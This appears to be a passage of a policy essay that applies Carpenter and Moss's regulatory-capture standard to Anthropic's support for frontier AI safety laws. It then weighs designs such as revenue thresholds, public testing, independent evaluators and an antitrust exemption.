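Companies often support rules that also benefit the public, so showing that Anthropic would profit from a rule doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a form that others can challenge, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

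| Part of the standard | Current evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A stated public interest | The state laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm; critics add competition, innovation and democratic control | Largely, but people disagree about how to balance these aims |
| A shift away from it | California and New York weakened their bills; Congress has passed no frontier safety law | Partly for the state laws; not for the pacing proposals |
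| Industry action | Companies drafted bills, lobbied and funded campaigns | Yes |
| Industry intent | Anthropic has accepted some costs, but has also sought some favourable terms | Unclear |

In the clearest shift so far, California and New York weakened their bills by dropping audits and lowering fines. Carpenter calls it corrosive capture when an industry weakens regulation that constrains it. Amodei is instead accused of wanting strong rules to keep competitors out. Even the state changes prove capture only if the audits and higher fines would have done more good than harm.

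The evidence about intent is mixed. Amodei lists disadvantages that Anthropic has accepted, such as the delayed release of Mythos, strict filters on biology questions and its dispute with the Pentagon. In September, TechRadar noted that no company backing the slowdown had named a model it would delay. Anthropic later named one, which makes its position more credible.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has listed actions by Anthropic that suggest a weaker commitment to safety. Anthropic dropped earlier commitments to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It also wrote a separate, weaker safety framework to comply with SB 53, and shared the draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety, but thinks that other considerations forced it to do so in several cases.

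Internal documents could provide better evidence of whether leading developers support safety rules to hold back competitors. A lobbying memo that recommended a threshold because it would burden a particular rival would support that charge. The charge would be weaker if the memo recommended the same threshold even though the developer expected to lose sales.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, in which an industry skews a rule in its favour but the rule still does more good than harm. Even if Anthropic obtained a favourable rule, legislators might do better to fix it than to repeal it.

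### Designs that would reduce the risk

| Design | How it limits capture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and spending thresholds | Spare small firms most fixed costs | May miss a small developer with a dangerous model |
| Publicly funded testing | Companies can't reward testers for a good result | Needs a large budget, and officials could misuse it |
| Independent appointment of evaluators | Companies can't choose a lenient evaluator | May assign someone without the right expertise; more outsiders see trade secrets |
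| Narrow antitrust exemption | Lets companies share safety information without agreeing on prices or output | May not cover an agreement to slow down |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. A training-compute threshold soon becomes outdated, and a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the compute it uses to answer. A revenue or spending threshold would handle these problems better, but it could miss a small company that matched a leading model at low cost. Legislators could narrow that gap by requiring every developer of a highly capable model to meet a few inexpensive duties, such as incident reporting.

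A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before it is released. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies could not choose their tester, but officials might use their new power over releases for political ends.

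Good public testing would also need far more money. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million. That would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each and leave nothing for compute. A federal fee on large developers, like the fees in New York and Illinois, could fund testing without letting companies choose the testers.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed evaluators without financial ties to developers and a system for assigning them, so that developers could not choose a lenient one (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The September draft bill let developers pay evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

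An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who appoints and pays an auditor matters a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the second group's readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut emissions.

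The experiment changed appointment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model could escape its developer's control. Random assignment would achieve less with only a few qualified AI evaluators, because most of them would already know the companies.

Lawfare suggests exempting safety cooperation from antitrust law, as US law already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The exemption could cover incident reports, test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but not prices, customers or release dates. Government lawyers could attend the meetings, and the exemption could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

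This exemption would not let developers agree on how fast to train models, which a coordinated slowdown requires. Widening it would make a cartel easier to hide. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a limit on training speed itself, as Amodei's November essay proposes with the waiting period. Developers could then follow the limit without discussing their pace with one another.
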